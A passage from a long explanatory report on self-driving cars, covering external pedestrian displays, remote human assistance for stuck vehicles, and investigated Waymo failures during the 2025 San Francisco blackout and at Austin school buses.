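| Car symbol with "giving way" | 14 of 23 | 2.3 seconds |
| Moving light that blinked | At most 3 of 18 | 1.9 seconds |
| None | – | 1.9 seconds |

Forty-three of the survey respondents had been waiting to cross. Only 17 of them noticed a display before they decided, and only 10 said it influenced them. Respondents most often named the car's speed (40%) or distance (29%) as the most important information in their decision, while 16% named the display. Almost everyone in the video crossed in front of the car, whatever the car displayed.

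The face attracted attention, but people took longer to cross in front of it, averaging 8.5 seconds compared with 7.6 seconds when the car had no display. Large and colleagues attribute the difference to curiosity, and some pedestrians stopped to take photographs. Crowding may also have contributed, because more than half of the pedestrians encountered the face. On a road with other traffic, it would be better for people to spend less time in the road and to look at other cars too.

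These results apply more to ordinary crossings than to difficult ones. Three of the four crossing points were zebra crossings, where pedestrians expect cars to stop, so the display could add little information. Most respondents were young, and they chose whether to answer the survey. Only 33 of the 64 firmly believed that the car was driving itself.

Large and colleagues borrowed the disguise from *Ghost Driver*, an earlier experiment at Stanford University (Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues, 2016). The Stanford researchers filmed 67 people as they met an apparently driverless Volkswagen with no display. They observed 49 of them at the exit of a car park, where pedestrians had priority, and 18 at a roundabout used by many cyclists. Of the 30 people they interviewed, 24 had noticed that no driver was visible and 26 thought the car was driving itself.

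Only two people clearly avoided walking in front of the car, and both looked for a driver who could explain what it was doing. This happened on the second day, when the hidden driver approached faster, stopped later and briefly moved off again just as people were about to cross. Others hesitated or stopped partway. One pedestrian waited to see what the car would do, started to cross, then stopped when it seemed about to set off. Rothenbücher and colleagues concluded that designers may not need special signals for most pedestrians.

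That conclusion might not hold when a car moves unpredictably. In their experiment, people coped without a driver as long as the car's movements were consistent, but some slowed down and kept searching for a driver once the movements became contradictory. A later hidden-driver study of 130 people in the Netherlands, *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors* (2020), found that pedestrians changed their behaviour around the car, so the calm crossings at Stanford may not be typical of every place.

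### Crossing in virtual reality

Displays have a clearer effect in virtual reality. In an experiment described by de Winter and Dodou, De Clercq and colleagues (2019) asked 28 people to hold down a button whenever they felt safe to cross in front of an approaching car. In the trials where the car stopped, it began braking 35 metres away, and its display changed to show that it was stopping at 50, 35 or 20 metres. They tested a front brake light, a smile, the word "walk" and a moving light strip, and all four made people feel safe sooner when the car was stopping. The gain was largest when the display changed at 50 metres, before the car had begun to slow.

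A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers those 15 metres in about a second, so an early display gives pedestrians about a second more notice than the car's movement can. De Winter and Dodou call this superhuman performance, because a human driver has no standard signal for "I am about to brake". However, pedestrians who act on the display early are at risk if the car doesn't brake as planned.

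For *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (2020), Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues had 60 people each make 50 crossings in a room-sized simulator at the University of Leeds, where they could walk freely across a projected single-lane road. A car came round a corner at 48 kilometres per hour and either stopped or drove on. In three-quarters of the trials where it stopped, a band of white light pulsed around the car. For half of the participants, the light came on one second before the car began to brake, and for the rest, one second after.

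The light meant that the car was yielding, and the car did yield the first 18 times it came on. On the 37th crossing, the light came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car kept going and reached the participant in under three seconds. About 35% of participants were on the road when the car passed, and some had walked far enough for it to hit them. Most of the others had waited at the edge for the car to slow down.

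Kaleefathullah and colleagues calculated the 35% after removing seven people for repeatedly walking out in front of cars that were not stopping. The figure may still overstate how many people would step out in front of a real car, because a simulated collision doesn't hurt.

It is easy to see why people trusted the light, but 18 correct signals are weak evidence for a decision with such a high cost. A standard estimate for someone who starts with no information, known as Laplace's rule of succession, puts the chance of failure after *n* successes and no failures at

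1 / (*n* + 2).

After 18 correct signals, this risk is 5%. With the payoffs in the earlier game of chicken, a pedestrian should cross only if the risk is below 1/101, which would take 100 correct signals in a row. The participants had also read an explanation of the light beforehand, which gave them another reason to trust it. But they could have reduced the risk much faster by waiting to see whether the car slowed down.

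Trust fell to about 2 on a scale of 1 to 10 after the failure and recovered almost immediately when the light worked again. When the light failed a second time, on the 50th crossing, some participants used to the late light were on the road as the car passed, but none of those used to the early light were. Kaleefathullah and colleagues suspect that the early-light group had learned to use the extra time to check the car's speed. They had expected the opposite result, so their explanation needs a separate test.

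The same failure could occur on a street even if the display works correctly. A car may turn on its light for a pedestrian 30 metres further along, and someone nearer may think the signal is meant for them. Kaleefathullah and colleagues suggest teaching people that a display may be meant for somebody else, but visitors and small children are unlikely to have been taught this.

### Whether displays are necessary

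Lee and colleagues (2021), cited by de Winter and Dodou, found that road users rarely communicate through explicit signals, such as gestures and flashing headlights, and concluded that automated vehicles may have little need for them. Pedestrians often cannot see the driver because of darkness, sunglasses or glare on the windscreen, but they still manage to cross. Sceptics therefore argue that displays would replace signals drivers rarely give, and would add more lights to streets that already demand a lot of attention.

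Defenders reply that signals can matter even if they are rare. In most encounters the car is obviously stopping or obviously not, but a signal may be needed in the rest. Onkhar and colleagues (2022) tested this online by varying when a driver made eye contact and when the car yielded. The car's movement had the most influence overall, and eye contact made no difference when the car was far away. But when the car was slowing down or waiting, eye contact made people considerably more willing to cross. In a study of a car park, pedestrians looked at the driver in 65% of encounters.

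This is a good reply to the argument from rarity, and it fits the Stanford results. People were already looking for a driver as the car approached, but most crossed normally without finding one. They hesitated and looked repeatedly for a driver when the car stopped and then started again. The reply also narrows the case for displays, which would be most useful at low speed and close range, when a pedestrian can't tell whether a car will stay where it is.

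De Winter and Dodou also cite a European sample of 56 collisions at junctions between vehicles and pedestrians or cyclists. In 36 of them, the pedestrian or cyclist had seen the vehicle but misjudged the situation. A display that announced a turn earlier could have helped some of these people, but it would do less for those who wrongly believed that the driver had seen them. A car that has failed to detect a cyclist cannot show "I have not seen you". The cyclist would have to notice that an expected "I see you" was missing, which is possible only if nearly every car gives that signal.

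Popularity is weaker evidence for displays because it doesn't establish that they prevent collisions. In de Clercq's experiment, 23 of the 28 participants liked the car without a display least. *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025) also found that pedestrians preferred vehicles with displays, especially visual ones such as text and speedometers. But in one study on a busy city street, people walked past a light strip without noticing it, then said they liked the idea. Preferences do help a company decide what its customers will accept.

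Longer exposure may make displays more useful. Monzel and colleagues (2021) fitted front brake lights to 102 vehicles at an airport for three and a half months, then surveyed and interviewed 197 staff who had encountered them. The staff reported good experiences more often than bad ones and saw the lights as a way to understand and predict the vehicles' behaviour. Airport staff work around the same vehicles every day, so they have far more opportunity to learn a new signal than pedestrians who only occasionally meet an equipped car.

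### Self-driving cars on video

For *The Halting Problem* (2023), Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen closely analysed short sequences from 18 hours of footage in 70 YouTube videos of self-driving cars, according to the University of Copenhagen (2023). Nobody had instructed the pedestrians or arranged for the cars to stop correctly.

The university's press release, which WordDisk reproduces, describes a family waiting at the side of a road. A self-driving car slowed as it approached, and the two adults waved it on, but it stopped beside them for 11 seconds. When the family gave up waiting and began to cross, the car moved off, and they jumped back onto the pavement. A passenger wound down the window and shouted an apology for the car.

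The car's movements signalled to the family that they could cross, but it then set off without warning. A human driver who had changed their mind would probably have noticed the adults' wave, or at least looked at the family before moving. The main fault was arguably in the driving, since a light reading "giving way" would have made the car's departure even more dangerous. But a signal that the car was about to set off would have given the family a reason to stay on the kerb. A reply to the adults' wave could also have helped, but only if the software had recognised the wave and interpreted it correctly.

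People tend to upload videos in which something interesting happens, so this footage can show how an encounter goes wrong but not how often. It also dates from 2023 or earlier, and driving software has changed considerably since then. The footage is still useful because it shows cars stopping for no reason the people around them can identify, a problem that the crossing experiments mostly excluded.

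### Why the laboratory and the street disagree

Attention probably explains much of the difference. Participants in a simulator watch one approaching car and know that it will do something relevant, while pedestrians on a street may be talking to a friend, looking at a phone or watching traffic from both directions. Kaleefathullah and colleagues even made their light band brighter after people in pilot tests overlooked it. This suited their aim of studying what people do after noticing a signal, but their experiment therefore cannot show how many people would notice a dimmer one outdoors.

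The size and position of a display matter too. In Nottingham, people looked at a car with a light strip above the windscreen for no longer than at a car without a display, but they looked longer when the car had a panel on the bonnet. Researchers who test only a discreet strip in the field may therefore wrongly conclude that displays in general are useless.

Experimenters also remove the danger. In the hidden-driver studies, a person was ready to brake for anyone who made a mistake. Researchers who use a real automated vehicle have to take similar precautions. In *Peeking Ahead of the Field Study* (2026), 20 people in Japan encountered an automated vehicle that either stopped or drove past, while an experimenter operated its display and monitored safety from the roadside. Such trials provide realistic speeds and distances, but researchers still schedule the encounter and decide the car's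 action in advance.

Most laboratory experiments have also involved one pedestrian and one car. On a real street, several vehicles may send different signals. *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) raised this concern and tested linked displays with 32 people in virtual reality. These displays give pedestrians a single message from all the vehicles. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026) used eye tracking to study how displays interfere with crossing on multi-lane streets, and *eHMI for All* (2026) tested one display with pedestrians, cyclists and drivers, some of them distracted.

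Fitting only some cars with displays that warn pedestrians of danger may be worse than fitting all or none. *Neuroergonomic evaluation of risk warning eHMI penetration rates* compared these three conditions. When every vehicle had a display, pedestrians matched their decisions more closely to the size of the gap in traffic than when none did, without extra mental effort. When only some vehicles had one, pedestrians' mental workload rose, they were less aware of the situation, and they crossed less often in front of the equipped vehicles. If displays were introduced gradually, this mixed stage could last for decades.

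### When the vehicle does not know what to do

In nearly all of these experiments, the car had already decided whether to stop, and the display only had to show that decision. The car behind the stopped lorry may have no decision to show, because its software may still be comparing waiting with passing or may have sent a question to a remote assistant. If the display shows the software's current best guess, the message may have to change several times in a few seconds, which could confuse people as the stopping and starting did at Stanford.

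*Designing a new language for cars*, from Eindhoven University of Technology, supports the case for displays with a hypothetical example. A self-driving car wants to turn left into a narrow road, but the way in is blocked by a car waiting for it to go first. A light or sound could break the deadlock by showing that the self-driving car is giving up its priority. This would work if the self-driving car had correctly identified the deadlock and decided to wait, but not if its software had mistaken the other car for a parked one.

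An unexpected event also tends to put more people around the car, and they need different information. Beside the lorry there may be a pedestrian on the kerb, an oncoming van, a cyclist approaching from behind and the lorry's driver carrying boxes. If the car shows "giving way" to the van, the pedestrian may think the message is for her and step in front of the van. The international guidance describes a better arrangement for one such case, in which a car at a crossing displays a message to the driver behind that people are crossing ahead. Front and rear displays can show different messages to some audiences, but the pedestrian and the van driver both see the front one.

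A stuck vehicle can truthfully display a message such as "waiting for assistance" without understanding the situation, as long as it recognises that it has asked for help. De Winter and Dodou suggest something similar. They argue that displaying the driving mode would be useful if a car behaves indecisively, and that a display could show whether the car understands the situation. Published tests of a "waiting for assistance" message are hard to find. The "I SEE YOU" experiment tested the opposite case, a car that had understood a gesture.

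Such a message could get the drivers behind to stop waiting for the car to move, and it might prompt the lorry's driver to come over and explain. It could also lead people to treat the car as parked. A pedestrian might walk close in front of it or stop to read the text just as a remote assistant's answer sets the car moving, much as the car in the video moved off after 11 seconds. A useful trial would therefore have to include the restart. The message would change, the car would stay still for a few more seconds, and the experimenters would record whether everyone had moved out of its way.

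## Experiments with human helpers

Asking for help is more useful when people answer quickly and accurately. The fleet model above used an assumed time of one minute per request, and the school bus example used an assumed helper error rate of 5%. Experiments give some idea of the real values, although most took place in simulators and many used students instead of trained staff.

### What a helper has to work out

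A driver who comes up behind the stopped lorry has been watching the street for several minutes, but a remote assistant first sees the street when the request arrives. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) describes the assistant's task using a standard three-level model of *situation awareness*: perception, such as noticing the lorry, its hazard lights and a cyclist; comprehension, such as realising that the lorry is unloading; and projection, such as predicting that the cyclist will swing out to pass.

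Drivers update all three continuously, whereas a remote operator "drops in" and has to build them from nothing. Video also gives weaker depth cues than direct sight, the sound is poor, and the operator cannot feel the vehicle move. But the vehicle's sensors may show things that a driver would miss. Mutzenich and colleagues give the example of a crowd blocking the road. A human driver might edge through it, but not if the people were standing round a casualty, so the operator has to find out why the crowd is there.

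Understanding even a simple scene takes time. In one experiment that Mutzenich and colleagues review, people needed 7 to 20 seconds of video before they could reproduce the positions of vehicles on a three-lane road, and 20 seconds or more to judge the vehicles' relative speeds. In field trials of semi-autonomous vehicles on several kinds of terrain, remote operators took about 29 seconds to understand the situation when the vehicle reported that its plan had failed, but 162 seconds when it could not give a cause.

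Unfamiliar situations are likely to produce the longer times, because a vehicle cannot report a problem it cannot classify. If every request took 162 seconds, the 40 helpers in the fleet model could finish only 15 requests a minute instead of 40. City streets differ from the terrain in those trials, and operators who can rewind the video, as Waymo's can, may recover some of the missing history. But the comparison suggests that events new to the software could increase both the number of requests and the time each one takes.

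Better displays can help. In *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance*, Schrank, Kaas and colleagues (2026) gave 37 people a remote assistance task at a busy simulated junction, with and without fog. They saw the scene from the driver's position, from above and behind the vehicle, or from directly overhead. The camera position affected how long they took to decide, but the best position depended on the situation. In some trials, the display also used data from the vehicle's sensors to draw boxes round other road users, which helped compensate for the fog. In an earlier experiment by the same group, such boxes reduced collisions when people cleared a vehicle to make a difficult left turn.

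The boxes in that earlier experiment marked only the road users who mattered for the turn. In an unfamiliar situation, the software may fail to identify who matters. It also cannot draw a box around someone it has not detected, and a helper who relies on the boxes may overlook that person.

Helpers may also be doing something else when a request arrives. Newcastle University (2024) reported that distraction and multitasking significantly slowed remote drivers' responses and impaired their decisions. A company that gives helpers other work during quiet periods may therefore get slower responses and worse decisions when a vehicle requests help.

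### Delay when a person drives from a distance

Researchers have studied delay mostly in remote driving, where it makes steering difficult. A remote driver who sees the car drifting left steers right, but the picture doesn't change at once, so the driver may steer further right and overcorrect. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels 2 metres in 150 milliseconds, 4 metres in 300 and 7 metres in 500. Remote drivers often compensate by slowing down, or by moving a little and waiting to see the result.

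*Teleoperation* (Neumeier, Wintersberger and colleagues, 2019) tested 28 people in a driving simulator and found that a delay of about 300 milliseconds already made their driving worse, while a varying delay did not consistently worsen it. The participants also lost confidence in remote driving during the study. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people controlling a small mobile robot first slowed down significantly when the delay rose from 200 to 300 milliseconds, and their accuracy fell as the delay increased.

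Shorter delays seem to cause less trouble. Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman (2025), in *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving*, had 29 students drive a simulated city route with pedestrian crossings, traffic lights and vehicles to overtake. A delay of 150 milliseconds did not significantly worsen their driving or increase their workload compared with 50 milliseconds. A display that showed the car's probable current position also made no difference, perhaps because there was little to correct. In an earlier simulation that Musicant and colleagues review, a 500-millisecond delay cut speed by 30% and made drivers stray about two and a half times as far from their path, but a similar display recovered much of the lost performance.

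These results do not establish a safe limit, because an experiment with only 29 participants can miss a small effect. Steering and braking were slightly sharper at 150 milliseconds. An earlier experiment by Musicant and other colleagues found more episodes of hard steering at that delay on roads between towns, so the driving task matters as well as the length of the delay.

Remote drivers also make mistakes on real roads. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) covers 14,292 kilometres that trainees drove remotely in Las Vegas with a safety driver on board. The safety drivers made 183 interventions that the researchers counted as relevant, about one every 78 kilometres. In each, the safety driver took over, but a crash would not necessarily have followed otherwise. *Learning from Disengagements* (2025) analysed how interventions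 over the same distance varied with the 25 remote drivers' experience.

### Why an old picture matters more than slow steering

A latency limit for remote driving does not apply to remote assistance, because the vehicle keeps steering and braking without waiting for the network. If the assistant needs 20 seconds to decide, another 300 milliseconds of delay lengthens the response by only 1.5%. In *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (2024), eight specialists at a workshop in Munich judged that remote assistance would work better over an unstable connection, because the vehicle receives separate instructions, whereas remote driving needs a continuous stream.

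The danger in remote assistance is that the scene changes before the answer arrives. In those 20 seconds, a pedestrian can walk 28 metres and an oncoming car at 50 kilometres per hour can travel 278 metres. If an assistant sees a clear road in the picture and tells the car behind the lorry that nothing is coming, that may no longer be true when the car gets the answer.

Some answers stay true for longer than others. "The lorry's driver is unloading" may hold for several minutes, but "the other lane is clear" for only two seconds. The vehicle can check the lane again just before it moves, but it can detect a change only if its sensors reach far enough along the lane. If the lorry blocks their view, the vehicle can't tell whether the assistant's answer is still true.

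Frozen video is more dangerous than delayed video because it makes a street look calm. The helper's screen in Waymo's patent application therefore shows the age of the video. Picture quality may also matter more in remote assistance than in remote driving. An assistant reading a handwritten sign would probably prefer a sharp image that arrives a second late to a blurred one that arrives at once, but a one-second delay would be intolerable for someone steering a moving car.

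Even a short delay can be dangerous if the assistant decides when a vehicle moves, as at Koopman's one-lane bridge or in the left-turn experiment. A late "go" can send the vehicle into a gap that has already closed.

### Choosing, drawing or driving

Helpers can assist a vehicle in several ways. They can label an obstacle as something the vehicle may ignore, choose one of the paths it offers, click a series of points for it to follow, draw a path, or drive the vehicle themselves. Three experiments compared some of these methods.

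Nick, Käppler and Deml showed 18 people videos of six real driving situations and had them respond with a pen on a touchscreen (*Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*). Colley, Westhauser and colleagues had 23 people with no experience of remote control guide simulated cars through motorway roadworks (*Introducing ROADS*, 2025). One to four cars asked for help at once, and participants had two minutes to deal with them all. Wolf, Taupitz and Diermeyer had seven experts guide a one-tenth-scale car round a 30-metre track (*Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?*, 2024).

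| Study | Form of help | Typical time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick and colleagues | Label the obstacle | 28 seconds | 5.0 |
| | Draw a path | 34 seconds | 6.9 |
| | Set points | 36 seconds | 6.2 |
| Colley and colleagues | Choose an offered path | – | 6.1 |
| | Set points | – | 8.0 |
| | Draw a path | – | 9.7 |
| Wolf and colleagues | Set points with a mouse | 101 seconds | 34 |
| | Steer directly | 80 seconds | 53 |

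The studies used different tasks and scales, so figures are comparable only within a study. The differences in time between Nick and colleagues' three methods were not statistically significant, but labelling involved significantly less work than the other two. They measured performance by time, which does not show whether people chose the right label or a safe path.

In Colley and colleagues' experiment, choosing an offered path was clearly the easiest method. Getting a car through the roadworks took at least three choices, compared with seven sets of points or ten drawn paths at the initial zoom level. When four cars called at once, participants who drew paths left far more requests unresolved. Average workload across the three methods rose from 5.5 with one car to 9.5 with four. A helper who handles one request comfortably may therefore do much worse when several arrive at once.

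Cars also stayed closer to the middle of a lane when people chose among paths, partly because the software drew the forward paths along the lanes. Colley and colleagues assumed that the vehicle could still generate a workable path and lacked only permission or confidence to take it. If the right course lies across a pavement or behind a fire engine, it may not be among the paths offered. Drawing a path then takes more effort but is still possible, which may be why Motional's agents do it so often.

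Direct steering was the fastest method on Wolf and colleagues' track, but the experts liked it least. There were no collisions with any method, though the route was wide and nothing unexpected happened on it. One participant felt better able to react to unforeseen events when steering directly. The test could not confirm this because the track was empty.

Specialists in the *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* workshop considered several problems. One was similar to the stopped lorry case and involved a vehicle double-parked beside a solid centre line. Correcting the vehicle's perception and choosing a path tied for first place in their rankings for this problem. For a left turn through busy oncoming traffic, they preferred remote driving with automatic collision avoidance, and half of them thought that correcting the vehicle's perception could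 not solve the problem. They also ranked this form of remote driving first overall because it would work in more kinds of situation, although they ranked it as slower and more demanding than the simpler forms of assistance.

These are opinions, but they explain why the simplest form of help is not always the best. Labels and menus are quick because designers have already worked out the possible answers. In *Guiding, not Driving* (2025), 14 people, nearly all with long experience of operating vehicles remotely, tried a menu of commands such as "bypass from left". All but one thought the approach realistic and desirable. One participant estimated that commands would be enough in seven of ten cases and that the other three would need manual driving. The participants clicked through prepared screens, so the study could not test that estimate.

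### Asking the driver for one decision

When an autonomous car with a driver on board has a problem, it usually hands over all the driving. In *Towards Cooperative Driving*, Walch, Sieber and colleagues asked drivers for a single decision instead. In a simulator, 32 people watched film trailers while the car drove along a rural road. A broken-down vehicle then blocked the lane just beyond a right turn. The car announced an unidentified obstacle, slowed down and asked what to do.

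In half its questions, the car offered to turn right before the obstacle or hand control to the driver. In the rest, it also offered to pass the obstacle on the left. If the driver chose one of the car's proposals, the car carried it out. Drivers took an average of 10.5 seconds to answer with two options and 11 seconds with three. They accepted 238 of 256 workable proposals (93%), and 26 of the 32 drivers said they preferred this arrangement to driving through the situation themselves.

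The method leaves little time for a driver who decides to take over. The car allowed 18 seconds before it reached the obstacle, and the initial warning took four seconds. An answer that took 11 seconds left only three. In an experiment that Mutzenich and colleagues cite, drivers who had been playing on a tablet needed five to eight seconds to take back control. Walch and colleagues' simulated car stopped by itself if nobody answered, but a real car would also need to be able to stop safely after a late answer.

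*Strong Together* (2020) tested how a driver could help a car that had stopped at a crossing for a pedestrian who was standing there but did not intend to cross. Without help, the car took 40 seconds to get moving again. When the 24 participants could tap "go", it took 13 seconds on average, about the same as when they took the wheel (14 seconds). When the car explained the problem and asked whether the pedestrian wanted to cross, it took 24 seconds.

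The explanation added 11 seconds because the driver could already see the pedestrian. A remote assistant who has just joined might save time by reading it. The pedestrian never crossed, so "go" was always the right answer. The experiment therefore could not measure how often a hurried driver would tap "go" by mistake.

### How a question can influence the answer

The wording of a question can distract a helper from the real problem. If the car behind the lorry asks "Is the left lane clear?", the helper can truthfully answer yes without noticing that the lorry is at the end of a queue. A yes-or-no question works only if the software has already identified what matters. "Why has the lorry stopped?" would be a better question, although its answer is harder to formalise.

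The vehicle's own suggestion can also influence the answer. In 128 of Walch and colleagues' trials, a road sign meant that none of the car's proposals was workable, yet drivers accepted a proposal in 19 of those trials (15%). They accepted workable proposals 93% of the time. At these rates, if a proposal initially has a 50% chance of being workable, the driver's approval should raise that to about 86%. Approval from a helper who accepted only 5% of unworkable proposals and rejected only 5% of workable ones would raise it to 95%.

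It is unclear how many of the 19 mistakes came from trusting the car. Three of the ten people who made them said they had trouble interpreting the sign, and those three accounted for five of the mistakes. The experiment also had no comparison group that decided without a suggestion. On the other hand, Walch and colleagues had warned everyone that some proposals might break traffic rules, and rewarded participants for committing few violations. Drivers who had seen hundreds of good proposals and no bad ones might check less carefully than these participants did.

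Experienced operators do reject suggestions. In *Guiding, not Driving*, four of the 14 operators were reluctant to use a suggested U-turn at a busy junction because it would not help the vehicle join the traffic and continue on its route. However, the operators were under no time pressure, and the researchers had asked them to comment on the commands.

A message can also influence whether people act at all. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (2026) found that a visual alert reduced unnecessary interventions by remote operators, apparently because it reassured them that doing nothing was acceptable. Unnecessary interventions take up operators' time and can introduce errors. But the same reassurance could discourage a necessary intervention if the software has misinterpreted the scene and wrongly reports that all is well.

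One way to reduce this influence is to ask for the helper's view before showing the vehicle's. In a second study, *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, Mutzenich and colleagues (2021) had ten people watch eight driving videos and describe in their own words what was happening and what could happen next. This let the viewers mention things that a fixed questionnaire might have left out. In a control centre, asking for such descriptions would make every request take longer, so a company might do it only when a mistake could injure someone. The school bus case in Austin showed that even a one-word answer can have serious consequences. The company could also include deliberately wrong proposals in training sessions and measure how often its staff accept them.

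### Robots that ask people nearby

Someone standing next to a machine can often see more than a remote assistant and can move things. Carnegie Mellon University's CoBots, wheeled robots that carried objects and escorted visitors round an office building, were designed to use such help. They had no arms, so they asked people to press the lift buttons. A robot unsure of its position could ask a person to confirm where it was. Stephanie Rosenthal, Manuela Veloso and their colleagues called this symbiotic autonomy, because the robots did jobs for the same people who helped them.

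In *Is Someone in this Office Available to Help Me?* (2012), Rosenthal, Veloso and Anind Dey found that several of the building's occupants were willing to help, but their own work limited when they could, and the person nearest the robot was not always available. For *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks* (2012), Rosenthal and Veloso asked potential helpers how far they would walk, when a robot could interrupt them and how often they would help. They then designed a planner that weighs waiting at the lift against going to an office to fetch someone.

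How often a robot asks the same person matters because a robot that always asks the nearest person gives most of the work to whoever sits by the lift. If people get tired of being asked, the robot also waits longer. If someone passes a stuck robot every two minutes and 30% of passers-by agree to help, the robot needs to ask 3.3 people on average, which takes about 7 minutes. If repeated requests reduce the rate to 10%, it needs to ask ten people on average, which takes about 20 minutes. These rates are illustrative, and the real ones probably depend on the place, the weather and how much effort helping takes.

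In 2009, the artist Kacie Kinzer released a small cardboard robot in Washington Square Park in New York. It could only roll straight ahead, and it carried a flag that named its destination and asked for help. It crossed the park in 42 minutes with help from 29 strangers. The count excludes people who walked past, so it doesn't give a response rate. People may also be more willing to help a smiling cardboard toy than a company's machine.

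*With a Little Help of Humans* (2022), by Anna Dobrosovestnova, Isabel Schwaninger and Astrid Weiss, is a field study of commercial delivery robots stuck in snow in Tallinn, Estonia, and of the passers-by who freed them. A push can help even in a situation nobody planned for, because the person can see the snow and doesn't need the robot to explain it. Pushing is less suitable for a car, which is too heavy to lift and dangerous to stand in front of. A passer-by could still tell the car why a lorry has stopped, but the car couldn't easily check whether the person was right or even serious.

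Critics object that companies are using unpaid labour. If 1,000 robots each needed two one-minute pushes a day, the public would provide 33 hours of work daily, roughly as much as four full-time employees. The CoBots' helpers received the robots' services, whereas a passer-by who frees a delivery robot helps a company deliver someone else's order. Defenders can reply that people also hold doors open for strangers and that many enjoy helping a robot. In *Helping-as-Work and Helping-as-Care* (2023), Dobrosovestnova and Tim Reinboth argue that such help can be seen as both work and care.

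The objection is stronger when a company plans its service around free help instead of sending its own staff, and stronger still when people have little choice about helping. Most pedestrians can walk round a robot stuck on a dropped kerb, but a wheelchair user may have to get it moved before they can leave the road.

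## Investigated failures on public roads

Experiments usually test one step, such as how quickly a helper answers or whether a pedestrian notices a light. On a public road, a car has to recognise that something is unusual, choose a response, get help if it needs any and move off again, and it can fail at any of these steps. Nearly all of the best-documented recent failures involve Waymo.

Most of the records involve two federal agencies. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates why accidents happen and recommends changes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and receives manufacturers' recall filings. A robotaxi company usually carries out a recall by sending its cars a software update, sometimes before it files the paperwork. Investigators often publish a sequence of events long before they determine a cause, so some of these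 accounts may still change.

### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Fortune reported that some Waymo cars stopped in place with their hazard lights blinking, and others stopped in the middle of intersections, where drivers had to swerve round them. One resident saw five of the cars crowding the intersection outside their flat.

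According to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's account of the event, its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistant before it crosses. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time, many cars sent requests at once, which created a backlog, and the waiting cars added to the existing congestion.

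Asking for help failed, and it could have failed even if every answer was correct. The staffing calculation for a fleet shows how this happens when a single cause produces many requests. Waymo has not published the number of requests or the waiting times, so outsiders can't tell how far demand exceeded capacity. The size of the fleet is also uncertain. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) put it at about 1,000 cars in the city, while Local News Matters wrote that more than 1,500 became inoperable.

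Outside experts first thought the cars might have lost contact with the remote centre, because the blackout also disrupted mobile networks. In its account, Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog and does not mention lost connections. The two causes would look the same from the street, because in both cases a car requests help and gets no answer. But extra staff would help only with a backlog, and a car that has lost its connection needs a way to clear the junction by itself.

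Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He said the company should have suspended service as soon as the cars started having trouble. Waymo paused the service on Saturday evening. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, said he had heard that Waymo cars were blocking emergency vehicles. He said he called the company's chief executive to ask for the cars to come off the road immediately, and the company complied.

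Koopman's reading explains why the trouble lasted so long, but the software also contributed because it determined when the cars asked for help. As its main fix, Waymo is giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". The cars should then make fewer requests in the next blackout, but humans will also catch fewer of their mistakes at those junctions.

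The fix would do less after an earthquake, Koopman's own example. Cars might meet fallen masonry, cracked roads and improvised diversions, and information about the power supply would not help them handle these. Suspending the service early would help whatever the cause, but a company still has to get its cars out of the way. Waymo instructed its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to its depots in waves. Koopman also recommended mock disaster drills with city officials. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, rejected the idea that the blackout was an edge case, since California often loses power.

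### The Austin school bus

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own explanation, describes features that keep Waymo's cars from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. Waymo's problems with school buses in Austin, Texas, began with these features. In mid-September 2025, most of the fleet received software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights, wrongly calculated that they were in its way, and drove on to make room for it while children might still have been crossing.

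The features already existed and became dangerous only when the new predictions wrongly indicated that the bus needed the car to move. Yielding is usually cautious, but here it meant driving past a bus that the law required the car to wait for.

Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September. It found the cause in October and updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. By then it knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault, but no collisions. NHTSA had meanwhile opened an investigation after a media report about a Waymo car that came out of a side street and passed in front of a stopped bus.

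Eight weeks after the update was complete, on 12 January 2026, another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account:

1. At about 7:55 in the morning, in clear weather, a westbound school bus stopped in the right-hand lane of a street with no central divider. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out.
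2. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped. It was the first vehicle to do so.
3. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.
4. The stationary Waymo car asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
5. A fourth car passed, this time in the lane beside the Waymo car.
6. A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
7. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same.

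Nobody was hurt. The car was right to stop and ask for help, but it received a wrong answer and acted on it. As the earlier calculation about weighing fallible advice showed, whether it should have followed that answer depends on the software's confidence level before the answer arrived, which the NTSB has not published.

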